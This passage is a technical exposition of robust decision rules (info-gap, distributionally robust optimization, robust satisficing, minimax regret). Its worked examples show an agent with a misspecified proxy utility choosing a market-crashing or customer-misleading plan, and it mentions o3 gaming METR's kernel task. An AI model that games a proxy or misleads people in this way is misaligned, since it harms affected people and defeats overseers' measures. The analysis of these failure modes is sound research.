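They also compare info-gap with a more permissive standard from the theory of *imprecise probability*, which represents an agent's uncertainty by a set of distributions instead of one. An option is *maximal* if no other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. When $L^*$ rises throughout the range from 0 to $h$, every info-gap choice over that range is maximal at level $h$. In the herd example at 0.15%, testing any number of animals from 1 to 10 is maximal, and the info-gap choice is the top of that range. (Testing none is not maximal only because of a quirk in the cost formula, by which testing one animal is free and testing none costs 1,000.)

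These results show that the options info-gap recommends can be defended, but they do not answer the objection about the estimate, because Γ-minimax at the matching level uses the same uncertainty set.

### A plan that usually fails and still counts as robust

Sniedovich's other objection is that info-gap theory ranks options by their performance in a small region around the estimate, which there is no particular reason to believe contains the truth. Ben-Haim recommends the theory for severe uncertainty, when the estimate is poor and may be substantially wrong. But the robustness calculation starts at this estimate and moves outward only until it reaches the first failure, so nothing beyond that failure affects the result.

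In a small example of how badly this can go, the only unknown is how far the market will move next year. The designers estimate no change but consider anything from a 50-point fall to a 50-point rise possible. They need a true utility of at least 3 and have two plans, D and E. Plan D yields a utility of 6 minus the size of the move in either direction. Plan E yields 0 if the market rises by more than 2 but less than 4 points, and 10 otherwise.

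| | Plan D | Plan E |
|---|---|---|
| Moves for which the plan earns enough | -3 to 3 | all except between 2 and 4 |
| Share of the possible range | 6% | 98% |
| Robustness | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of success if errors have a standard deviation of 1 | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| Chance of success if errors have a standard deviation of 10 | 24% | 92% |

The info-gap rule selects D, which fails over 94% of the range. Widening the range to 5,000 points each way would reduce the share of the range where D succeeds to 0.06% but leave its robustness at 3. Sniedovich proves in general that widening the range in this way doesn't change robustness, and calls the ignored region "No Man's Land". The ranking also depends on the designers' initial estimate. If they had expected a 10-point rise, D would have a robustness of zero and E would have one of 6.

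His own example is a portfolio of two assets that must return at least 10. The most robust portfolio has 60% in the first asset if the estimated returns are 16 and 14, and 40% if they are 14 and 16. As the estimates change from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the first asset's share rises from 0% to 100%. An investor who regards the estimates as guesses has no reason to prefer any of these portfolios to the others.

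Sniedovich presents the result as a dilemma. Either the estimate is good and the uncertainty is not severe, or the estimate is poor and the investor learns little by searching around it.

### Which replies meet the charge

Ben-Haim argues that the analysis is not local, because it uses a family of sets that usually expands without limit. This does not answer the objection, because the calculation stops at the first failure and larger sets never affect the ranking. Plan E would have a robustness of 2 even if it failed everywhere beyond that point.

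His better reply is that the analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be before the plan fails, without assuming that the estimate is correct. For plan D, the limit is 3 points, wherever the market ends up. The step from "D tolerates a larger error" to "choose D" needs a further argument.

The last two rows of the table, which assume normally distributed errors centred on the estimate, show what such an argument would have to establish. D is the better bet if the standard deviation is 1, D and E are about equal if it is 2, and E is far better if it is 10. Choosing D therefore makes sense only if one thinks the estimate is usually within a few points of the truth, but info-gap users are supposed not to need beliefs about the size of the error. Hayes and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2013, in a passage that *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental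 decision-making* (2013) reproduces. They object that users bring in plausibility ad hoc, in a way that is "incompatible with the theory's core premise".

The locality objection does not apply to some problems. When Ben-Haim's foraging animal needs 0.9 to survive, the late move succeeds wherever the early one does, so a different estimate would not reverse the ranking. The same is true of the herd example, because expected losses rise with the infection probability over the range in question. The objection applies when an option can fail close to the estimate and succeed again further away, as E does, or when different errors damage different options, as in the portfolio.

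Jan Sprenger, a philosopher of science, gives info-gap theory qualified support in *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012). He discusses an attempt to save the Sumatran rhino, in which conservationists compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. Captive breeding had the highest expected utility according to the experts' probabilities, and policy makers adopted it, with disastrous results. When Regan, Ben-Haim and others reanalysed the decision in 2005, they found that captive breeding was best only if the estimates were close to correct. With larger errors, a new reserve was more robust.

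This is a single case, and the analysts examined it after they knew the outcome, so it is weak evidence that info-gap would do better in general. Sprenger concludes that the approach improves on naive expected utility maximization but is clearly inadequate if the initial estimate is badly wrong. When scientists have several structurally different models, he wants policy makers to rely on conclusions that hold across them. Sniedovich similarly advises repeating the analysis around other estimates. This seems the most useful practical response to the charge, though an analyst must still decide which estimates to include and what to do when they lead to different choices.

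### Robust satisficing as a norm of rational choice

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) make a larger claim in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, that rationality requires robust satisficing when probabilities are unavailable. They say that most decisions in life involve ambiguity, where nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities. Someone who tries to maximize expected utility in such a case may be deceiving themselves, because the calculation needs numbers they do not have. Schwartz and his co-authors argue that a rational person should instead ask what outcome would be good enough and choose the option that produces it "under the widest set of circumstances".

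A problem with this formulation is that the info-gap rule prefers plan D, although plan E produces a good enough outcome under a much wider set of circumstances. Sniedovich's 2010 review of the paper makes this objection and adds that operations researchers had proposed choosing by the width of the acceptable set as early as 1972. He also asks how to decide what is good enough. Ben-Haim's robustness curves show how much robustness a planner gives up by setting each requirement, but the norm does not determine which requirement to set.

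The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine the norm more sympathetically in *Tough enough?* (2022). They discuss Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, rather than info-gap. Its users run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of the runs. In one study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and both together across 1,611 sets of assumptions. This method does reward width, so it would favour plan E.

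Mogensen and Thorstad describe the norm as attractive because a policy that is best according to one's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic according to others that the evidence does not rule out. They point out that maximin has a related fault, since its choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic distribution. A robust policy should do acceptably under more of the distributions that fit the evidence.

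Saying that a plan succeeds under more distributions requires measuring the size of each set of distributions, and such a measure looks like a probability over probabilities. If it is one, the distributions can be averaged into a single distribution, and the planner can go back to maximizing expected utility. For example, a person who gives equal weight to a 10% and a 30% chance of a crash in effect assigns a 20% chance to a crash. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that, on some views of evidence, no single distribution in the set is the correct one, and the rational state of mind is the whole set. A measure over the set is then not a probability, because it does not describe the chance that any member is the true one.

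They admit that this defence fails when the analyst counts possible futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. The 98% for plan E has this weakness. It weights every point of market movement equally, much as a uniform probability distribution would. E's advantage therefore also depends on an assumption about likelihood, although someone who thinks large moves are quite possible can accept that assumption more easily than the one that favours D.

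Mogensen and Thorstad then ask why a robust chooser should satisfice rather than choose the option that is *best* under the largest share of distributions. They compare this alternative to an election in which every distribution casts one vote. Suppose 60% favour a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone, so the combined policy wins. Splitting it into two versions with different subsidies may leave each with 30%, and the tax alone then wins with 40%. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where each distribution votes for every policy that is good enough under it. Both versions can then keep all 60%, so how the options are divided no longer changes the result.

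This argument works only if "good enough" is a fixed level. If it means "close to the best available option", adding an option can change which of the other options count as good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed level for catastrophes on independent grounds, because a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

The voting argument gives info-gap robustness little support, even though info-gap also uses a fixed requirement and an option's robustness does not depend on what else is available. In an approval vote over market movements, E would beat D by 98 to 6. Under the info-gap rule, the nearest failure determines an option's robustness, however many other cases favour the option. This is close to the veto that Mogensen and Thorstad dislike in maximin.

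They draw no firm conclusion about the norm. Other voting methods avoid some of the same problems without a threshold and may prove to be better models for robust choice. Track records cannot settle the matter yet either, since the policies will play out over very long periods.

### When the estimate is a utility function

Lempert and colleagues originally defined a robust strategy as one that does well under different measures of value as well as in different futures. Mogensen and Thorstad leave out the measures of value to simplify their discussion. But different measures of value are the main concern when the objective is misspecified, because the estimate at the centre of the analysis is then the proxy.

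In the four-plan example, the estimate is the profit function. At a requirement of 3, the calculation stops at an error level of 1.5, where plan C would start to fail. The utility functions within that distance give plan X values from -10 to 50, far above its true value of -100. The true utility function lies at an error level of 6, four times as far out. If the designers announced that a crash might be worth minus a million, no plan's robustness would change. The agent avoids X because the weight of 20 makes X's score unreliable, without considering any utility function in which a crash is as bad as it really is.

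The choice still turns out well because the profit function is wrong only about X. The distance between two whole utility functions can therefore overstate the danger. A proxy that is accurate for ordinary plans and very wrong for strange ones does no harm as long as the weights keep the agent choosing ordinary plans.

The danger is greater when the omission affects a plan that looks ordinary. Suppose that plan C earns its profit by misleading customers, and that its true utility is -10 instead of 6. Its score and weight do not change, so its robustness is still 1.5 and the agent still chooses it, although plan B would have given 4. The agent would switch to B only if the designers raised C's weight from 2 to more than 3, which they have no reason to do if they have not thought about the customers.

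Repeating the analysis around a second estimate can help with X. A market regulator might write a utility function that agrees with profit on the first three plans but gives X a score of -80. If every plan has a weight of 1, the agent would choose X when the analysis uses the profit function alone. At a requirement of 3, X tolerates an error level of 17 around the profit function and none around the regulator's, while C tolerates 3 around both. If the designers rank plans by the smaller figure, the agent chooses C without any special weight on X, even though the regulator's score for the crash is off by 20. But the regulator's function, like the profit function, leaves out the customers, so the agent still chooses C if its profit comes from misleading them.

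## Distributionally robust optimization: doubt about probabilities

The border inspectors in Troffaes and Gosling's example could choose by the highest expected loss over a set of infection probabilities. Operations researchers call this approach *distributionally robust optimization*, and they usually build the set around an estimate from data. The agent maximizes expected utility under the worst distribution in the set:

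$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(\rho)} \; \sum_s p(s)\, v(a, s), \qquad \mathcal{P}(\rho) = \{\, p : D(p, \hat p) \le \rho \,\}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimate, $D$ measures how far another distribution is from it, and the radius $\rho$ sets how much the agent doubts the estimate. At $\rho = 0$ the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If the set contains every distribution, the worst one puts all the probability on the option's worst state, and the rule becomes maximin.

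The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of all distributions that match them includes some that a good record of past sales would rule out. This led researchers in the 2010s to use sets of distributions close to an estimated distribution.

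Suppose an agent can take a sure 8 or a bet that pays 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9 and otherwise pays nothing. The bet has an expected value of 9, so a maximizer takes it. If the chance of losing is really $q$, the bet is worth $10(1-q)$, which falls to 8 at $q = 0.2$. The robust agent therefore declines the bet once its set includes a chance of losing above 20%. The radius at which this happens depends on the measure of distance.

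### Three measures of distance

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* and the *chi-squared divergence* both compare probabilities state by state. They use the likelihood ratio $L(s) = p(s)/\hat p(s)$, which is how many times more likely a state is under $p$ than under the estimate:

$$\text{KL}(p, \hat p) = \sum_s \hat p(s)\, L(s) \log L(s), \qquad \chi^2(p, \hat p) = \sum_s \hat p(s)\, \big(L(s) - 1\big)^2.$$

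Raising the chance of losing from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a ratio of 2 for losing and 0.889 for winning. The chi-squared divergence is then $0.1 \times 1^2 + 0.9 \times 0.111^2 = 0.111$, and the KL divergence is $0.2 \log 2 + 0.8 \log 0.889 = 0.044$. These are the radii at which the bet's worst case falls to 8. Conventions vary, and *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), for example, puts a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared sum, which would turn 0.111 into 0.056.

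Chi-squared divergence grows faster than KL divergence when a probability ratio is large. For example, a distribution in which the agent is certain to lose has a ratio of 10 for losing, which gives a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3.

Both divergences are infinite if $p$ gives any probability to a state that the estimate rules out. If the trading agent estimates its probabilities from a record with no falling markets, every distribution in a KL or chi-squared set of finite radius will give a falling market zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes such sets for leaving out too many relevant distributions.

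The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this problem. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the bet, moving 0.1 of the probability from a payout of 10 to a payout of 0 takes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ unit of work, so the worst case reaches 8 at a radius of 1. Lowering both payouts by 1 takes the same amount of work, so the set also contains a bet that pays 9 or -1, although the estimate gives those payouts no probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that with a large enough radius, the Wasserstein rule becomes worst-case choice over all the states. But using this distance requires deciding how far apart two states are, which is easy for payouts and harder for states like "calm market" and "new regulator".

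### The chi-squared worst case

For a chi-squared set, the worst case has a simple formula. Let $m$ be an option's expected value under the estimate, $\text{Var}$ its variance, and $v$ its value in each state. Since $L$ averages to 1 under the estimate, moving to another distribution changes the expected value by

$$\mathbb{E}_p[v] - m = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[(L - 1)(v - m)\big].$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most the root mean square of $L - 1$ times the root mean square of $v - m$. The root mean square of $L - 1$ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so it is at most $\sqrt{\rho}$. The root mean square of $v - m$ is the standard deviation. Therefore

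$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(\rho)} \mathbb{E}_p[v] \;\ge\; m - \sqrt{\rho \, \text{Var}}.$$

For the bet, the mean and the variance are both 9, so the right-hand side is $9 - 3\sqrt{\rho}$, which reaches 8 at $\rho = 1/9$.

The two sides are equal if the worst distribution can change the probability of each state in proportion to how far its value lies from the mean, raising it for values below the mean and lowering it for values above. This works until the probability of the best state reaches zero. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives the condition, written here in the present notation, as $\text{Var} \ge \rho\,(\max v - m)^2$. The bet satisfies it up to a radius of 9, where the worst distribution makes losing certain.

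When the condition fails, the formula can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a ticket pays 8 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01. It never pays less than the sure 8, but its variance is so large that the formula gives about -15 at a radius of 0.111. The true worst case is 8, because the opponent can at most reduce the probability of the 1,000 to zero. An agent that penalizes variance directly would therefore turn down a ticket that a distributionally robust agent has no reason to refuse. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes this point about investment portfolios, where the robust method penalizes only downside risk.

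### Exponential reweighting

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the worst case for a KL set. In terms of utility instead of loss, the opponent chooses $L$ to minimize $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[L v]$, subject to $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[L \log L] \le \rho$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[L] = 1$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the first constraint and $\mu$ for the second, the derivative in each state is zero when

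$$v + \lambda (\log L + 1) - \mu = 0.$$

Solving for $L$ and choosing $\mu$ so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$L(s) = \frac{e^{-v(s)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big]}.$$

The worst distribution therefore multiplies the probability of each state by a factor that falls exponentially with the state's value. Substituting this back leaves a problem with one unknown number in place of a search over distributions:

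$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(\rho)} \mathbb{E}_p[v] = \max_{\lambda > 0} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big] - \lambda \rho \Big\}.$$

For the bet at a radius of 0.044, the best $\lambda$ is about 12.3. Losing is 10 worse than winning, so the reweighting multiplies the odds of losing by $e^{10/12.3}$, or about 2.25. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a 20% chance of losing, and the worst case is 8. The same reweighting appears in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), as the worst-case prior in a decision model.

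Kuhn and colleagues show that the KL worst case is close to $m - \sqrt{2 \rho\,\text{Var}}$ for small sets. This approximation gives 8.1 for the bet, compared with the exact value of 8. Small chi-squared and KL sets therefore lead to similar choices once their radii are scaled to match.

Hu and Hong also prove that KL doubt gives an agent no reason to change its choice if it only wants to minimize the probability of some event. If one option has an estimated failure probability of 10% and another has 12%, the first option's worst-case probability is never higher than the second's, so the agent can choose the first at every radius. The rule affects the choice when options differ in how much the agent could lose, as the bet and the sure 8 do. If an agent only needs to meet a fixed requirement, as in info-gap theory, and its estimate already gives the probability of failure, the rule gives it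 no reason to choose differently.

### A guarantee from data

If the true distribution lies in the set, an option's lowest expected value over the set cannot be higher than its true expected value. So if the agent builds the set from data by a method that captures the true distribution 95% of the time, the option it chooses will have a true expected value no lower than its worst-case value at least 95% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues state this as an upper bound on expected losses.

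The bound holds for all options at once, so searching through more of them doesn't weaken it. This deals with part of the optimizer's curse, because every option's worst case allows for any sampling error within the set.

To find the radius for the bet, suppose the estimate of 0.9 is the share of wins in $N$ past plays. For large $N$, the chi-squared divergence between the observed and true frequencies is below about $3.84/N$ in 95% of samples. With this radius, the worst case is

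$$9 - 3\sqrt{3.84/N} = 9 - 1.96 \times \frac{3}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is the lower end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the mean. It reaches 8 at about 35 plays. An agent with a shorter record takes the sure 8, and an agent with a longer one takes the bet.

The agent has to subtract more for the same guarantee when there are more possible outcomes, because the set has to capture the probability of each one. With 100 outcomes, 3.84 becomes about 123, so the agent subtracts 5.7 times as much for the same standard deviation. Kuhn and colleagues describe large-sample results that, under regularity conditions, bring the number back down to 3.84, the value for a single quantity, if the agent only needs a confidence interval for the best achievable value.

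The Wasserstein radius needed to capture the true distribution can shrink very slowly as the number of samples $N$ grows. If the state consists of $d$ numbers and $d$ is above 2, the radius falls in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much when $d$ is ten. Kuhn and colleagues report that for some problems, such as linear prediction, researchers have proved guarantees with a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ whatever the dimension.

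These results assume that past observations are independent draws from the distribution the agent will face. That is reasonable for a small trader but much less so for plan X, which moves the whole market, because records of ordinary trading are not a sample of what happens after such a move.

### Maxmin expected utility and multiplier preferences

Economists reached the same rule by studying preferences. In a thought experiment from 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and another with an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with this preference, because red and blue would each need a probability below one half.

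A set of probabilities does explain it. If the share of red balls could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour in the unknown urn has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, found conditions on preferences under which a person acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and maximized the lowest expected utility over it. In ordinary expected utility theory, someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ must still prefer $f$ when a lottery might replace either one, with the same probability, by the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option pays the same in every state, because other options can act as a hedge. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 0.5 chance of winning in the unknown urn, whatever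 is in it.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a related rule into economics from control theory, where engineers design controllers that still work if the model of the machine is slightly wrong. An agent with *multiplier preferences* does not set a radius. Its imaginary opponent may choose any distribution but pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit of KL divergence:

$$\min_p \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[v] + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p, \hat p) \Big\} = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big].$$

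A low $\lambda$ means that the agent has little confidence in its estimate. At $\lambda = 12$ the agent values the bet at 8.53 and takes it. It switches to the sure 8 when $\lambda$ falls below about 6.6. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several versions of robust control to one another and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of maxmin expected utility. An agent with a fixed KL radius fits that theory, because it maximizes the minimum expected utility over all distributions within the radius.

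The right-hand side of the multiplier formula ranks options in the same order as the expected value of $-e^{-v/\lambda}$. An agent with multiplier preferences therefore makes the same choices as an agent that trusts its estimate completely but is more averse to risk.

Both approaches have a gap. Maxmin assumes that the truth is in the set, and multiplier preferences start from a single model. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine them for a decision maker who has several serious models and suspects that none is exactly right. They call the serious models "structured" and all other distributions "unstructured". With $Q$ as the set of structured models, the most tractable version of their criterion is

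$$\min_p \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[v] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} \text{KL}(p, q) \Big\}.$$

The agent considers every distribution but gives less weight to those far from all of its structured models. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, only the structured models count and the rule becomes maxmin.

Suppose the chance of losing the bet is 10% under one model and 15% under another. The bet is worth 8.5 under maxmin over the two models, and 8.53 under multiplier preferences around the 10% model with $\lambda = 12$, so in both cases the agent takes it over the sure 8. Under the combined criterion with $\lambda = 12$ the bet is worth only 7.86, so the two doubts together lead the agent to take the sure 8, though neither would alone.

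### Over-caution and the choice of radius

A common complaint is that the rule is too conservative because it plans for the worst case. In the bet, a robust agent that takes the sure 8 gives up 1 unit of expected value, and if the estimate of 0.9 was right, it gets only certainty in return.

In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) reply that critics count this loss of expected value but have no measure of the benefit. They propose *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which an option's worst case deteriorates as the set's radius starts to increase from zero. For chi-squared, KL and similar divergences, this sensitivity is proportional to the option's standard deviation. The agent that declines the bet therefore gives up 1 unit of expected value to reduce its standard deviation from 3 to 0. A designer can plot this trade-off for a range of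 radii and stop where further robustness would sacrifice too much expected value. If the sacrifice is too large at every radius, the designer can look for a better set of options. In their inventory example, a contract that lets the seller return unsold stock improves the trade-off.

This seems a good answer to the charge that the rule is conservative by definition. It does not show that the robust choice performs better on average. Gotoh and colleagues say that this is not guaranteed and that any gain is likely to be small.

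Under their measure, the type of set can also change which option is more fragile. With total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, the sensitivity is half the gap between an option's best and worst values. An option that loses 100 once in 10,000 times and otherwise loses nothing has a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 100, while the bet has a standard deviation of 3 and a gap of 10. The bet is therefore more fragile than this option under chi-squared but less fragile under total variation.

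A poorly chosen set can have no effect on the decision. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a seller deciding how much to stock. With the simplest Wasserstein set, every sensible order has the same sensitivity, so the robust seller orders the same amount as an ordinary maximizer over a large range of radii.

A KL set can also be too cautious to use. Hu and Hong prove that if an option's losses have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses become rare only slowly, its worst-case expected loss is infinite at every radius above zero. They warn that such tails are common in finance. They also admit that there may be no practical guidelines for setting the radius, especially for continuous distributions.

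The obvious way to set the radius is to use a 95% confidence level, but Gotoh and colleagues object that this ignores the options and what is at stake. Another approach is testing several radii on held-out data, though this rewards average performance and ignores robustness. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use *detection error probabilities*, which measure how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the estimate with the worst-case model. In the bet, the chance of losing is 10% under the estimate and 20% under the worst-case model. A statistician who picks the likelier of the two is wrong about 26% of the time after 20 plays and about 8% of the time after 100. It is therefore reasonable to worry about the worst-case model after 20 plays, but after 100 the data would probably have shown it to be wrong, so a radius that still includes it is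 hard to justify.

All of these methods use data about states of the world. As the data accumulate, the radius shrinks and the agent behaves more and more like an ordinary maximizer.

### When the utility function is wrong

If plan X earns 20 in every state of the market, its expected score is 20 under every distribution. Its variance is zero, and the exponential reweighting leaves every probability unchanged. Gotoh and colleagues prove for a broad class of sets that doubt leaves an option's value unchanged if and only if its payoff is constant. If the other plans also earn their usual 2, 4 and 6 in every state, the agent chooses X at every radius and gets a true utility of -100. The statistical guarantee still holds, because X's score is at least 20.

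A different kind of set would not help, because a plan that outscores the others in every state also outscores them under every distribution. The preferences economists study have the same limitation. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects maxmin with a stricter rule that requires all the distributions to agree, and it represents both with a set of probabilities and "a single utility index". Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use "misspecification" to mean a wrong model of the world, and the utility function in their criterion stays fixed.

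Doubt about probabilities can even make the agent choose X when a maximizer would not. In a version of the example where X earns a certain 5.5 and C earns 10 or 2 with equal probability, C still averages 6, so a maximizer chooses it. But C has a standard deviation of 4, and its worst-case expected value falls to 5.5 at a chi-squared radius of only about 0.016. At any larger radius, the robust agent chooses X and crashes the market.

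This could easily happen outside the example. Gaming a measure is often more reliable than doing the work, so an agent that prefers predictable scores has an extra reason to cheat. When o3 cheated on METR's kernel task, for example, its score hardly depended on how hard the problem was, while an honest program might have been slow.

The rule does offer some protection if the harm sometimes shows up in the proxy. Suppose X earns 21 with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 a regulator catches the agent and it loses 79. X still averages 20, but its worst case falls to 6, the score of C, once the rule allows for a 15% chance of getting caught. This takes a chi-squared radius of about 2, 18 times the radius at which the agent declined the bet. A radius based on even a modest amount of data would be much too small.

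### Utility errors that amount to errors in distribution

The likelihood ratio helps to identify which errors in utility this rule can handle. Hu and Hong use the identity $\mathbb{E}_p[v] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[L v]$, which means that changing the probabilities has the same effect on an expected value as multiplying the value in each state by $L(s)$. Write $U$ for the proxy and $T$ for the true utility. If

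$$T(a, s) = L(s)\, U(a, s) \quad \text{for every option } a,$$

where $L$ is never negative and averages to 1 under the estimate, then the agent with the wrong utility function is in the same position as one with the right function and the wrong probabilities. The designers gave some states too much importance and others too little, but within each state they ranked the options correctly. A set that contains the distribution $L \hat p$ then gives the usual guarantee, this time for the true utility.

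For a single option, a weaker condition is enough. Some change of probabilities makes the option's expected proxy score equal its expected true utility if that utility lies between the lowest and highest scores the proxy gives the option in states that are possible under the estimate. Plan X fails this condition when it always earns 20, because any average of its scores is 20 and its expected true utility is -100. It still fails when the regulator is included, because its lowest score is then -79, which is above -100. However, a large enough radius does lead the agent to avoid the plan in that case.

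Sometimes the designers can treat an error in the utility function as an error in probabilities. Many utility functions are weighted averages of several considerations, with shares that add up to 1. Mathematically, these shares behave like probabilities, so the agent can consider a set of possible shares around its estimate. Suppose the designers score each plan on profit and on market stability. A, B and C score 2, 4 and 6 on both, while X scores 20 on profit and -220 on stability. Equal shares give the true utilities of the four plans.

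If the designers mistakenly give stability a share of only 0.05, X scores 8 and a maximizer chooses it over C. But X's score falls to 6 when stability's share reaches 0.058, at a chi-squared radius of about 0.0015. A robust agent with any larger radius chooses C, even though the set would need a radius of 4.3 to contain the correct shares.

If the designers give stability a share of zero, X scores 20 under a chi-squared or KL set of any finite radius, because these sets never give a positive share to a consideration that had none. A Wasserstein set could give stability a positive share, but only if the designers had listed it as a consideration and decided how far it lies from profit. This form of robustness can therefore correct for undervaluing a consideration but not for leaving it off the list.

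The radius is also harder to justify here. A record of market prices is a sample of states and doesn't show how much stability should count. Designers could collect data on this by asking people to rate the results of each plan. If the ratings are independent and correct on average, the error from having too few is ordinary sampling error, and a radius such as $3.84/N$ is appropriate. But if the raters see only the account balance after plan X, every rating is 20, so the variance is zero and the agent chooses X however few ratings it has.

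## Target-based and regret-based rules

A distributionally robust agent needs data on how wrong its estimate could be to set the radius of its uncertainty set, and designers rarely have such data for a utility function. Target-based rules start instead from a result the designers would accept. Regret-based rules compare each option with the best alternative, which is meant to keep the agent from becoming too cautious when the uncertainty set is large.

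### How fast an option falls short

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, proposed a rule that begins, like info-gap, with a performance requirement, which they call a target. Info-gap measures how large an error an option can tolerate before it misses the requirement. Their rule measures how fast the option falls short of the target as the error grows. Let $\tau$ be the target and $d(s, \tilde s)$ the distance between a possible truth $s$ and the estimate $\tilde s$. The *fragility* of an option $a$ is the smallest $k \ge 0$ for which

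$$\tau - v(a, s) \;\le\; k\, d(s, \tilde s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The agent chooses the option with the lowest fragility. In the original version, $s$ is a probability distribution and $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, but the formula works for any kind of object with a defined distance between instances.

If the estimate is correct, the distance is zero, so the option must fully meet the target. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which applies the rule to a seller's revenue, therefore limits the target to the best expected revenue under the estimate. It recommends the rule for sellers who care about reaching a target, and worst-case optimization for those who want as much revenue as possible.

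In the four-plan example, the distance is the error level $h$, and a plan's worst case is its score minus $h \times w$. The condition becomes

$$\tau - \text{score} + h w \;\le\; k h \quad \text{for every } h \ge 0.$$

If there is no limit on $h$, the smallest such $k$ is the weight $w$ for any plan that scores at least $\tau$. A target of 3 rules out plan A, which scores 2. The fragilities of B, C and X are 1, 2 and 20, so the agent picks B and gets a true utility of 4.

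Info-gap picks C at the same target, because C can tolerate an error level of 1.5 and B only 1. But C does worse than B when errors are large. At an error level of 10, the worst case is -14 for C and -6 for B. The target rule takes such errors into account, which partly answers Sniedovich's complaint that info-gap ignores everything beyond the first failure. In this example, the extra caution lowers the agent's true utility by 2 units.

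The target rule has another advantage when the proxy is wrong. Under info-gap, the higher X's score, the larger its weight must be to stop the agent from choosing it. Under the target rule, a plan gets no credit for exceeding the target, so the agent rejects X however high its score, as long as X's weight is above 1, the weight of B. The agent chooses X only if the target is above 6, or if the designers trust X's score more than B's.

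This advantage depends on there being no limit on the error. If the designers know that the error level cannot exceed some $H$, a plan's fragility is

$$k = \max\Big\{0,\; w - \frac{\text{score} - \tau}{H}\Big\},$$

and a high score helps again. For example, if all four plans had a weight of 1 and $H$ were 20, X would have a fragility of 0.15 and C one of 0.85, so the agent would choose X. With equal weights and no limit, B, C and X would tie, and the rule would not say which to choose.

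### Minimax regret on the four plans

Savage's minimax regret still needs an uncertainty set. At $h = 1$, each plan's true utility lies within one weight of its score. A plan's regret is largest when its own utility is as low as possible and the best alternative's is as high as possible.

| Plan | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 38.5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 37 |
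| C | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| X | 0 | 40 | 8 |

The agent picks X and crashes the market because X has the smaller maximum regret. If it picked C, it might get 4 when X would have given 40, a regret of 36. If it picks X, its regret is at most 8, which happens when X gives 0 and C would have given 8. The weight of 20 was meant to express distrust of X's score, but it raises X's best case as much as it lowers its worst case, and the possible 40 increases the maximum regret of every other plan.

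If C and X were the only plans, their largest regrets at any $h$ above about 0.64 would be

$$\text{C: } 14 + 22h, \qquad \text{X: } 22h - 14.$$

The weights of the two plans add up to 22, and that sum appears in both expressions, so it doesn't affect the choice. Between any two options with symmetric, independent errors, minimax regret selects the one with the higher score, as a maximizer would.

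With all four plans available, the agent still chooses X when the set is widened to $h = 6$, even though the set then includes the truth, because the largest regret is 118 for X and at least 141 for the others. The agent switches to A only when $h$ exceeds about 21.

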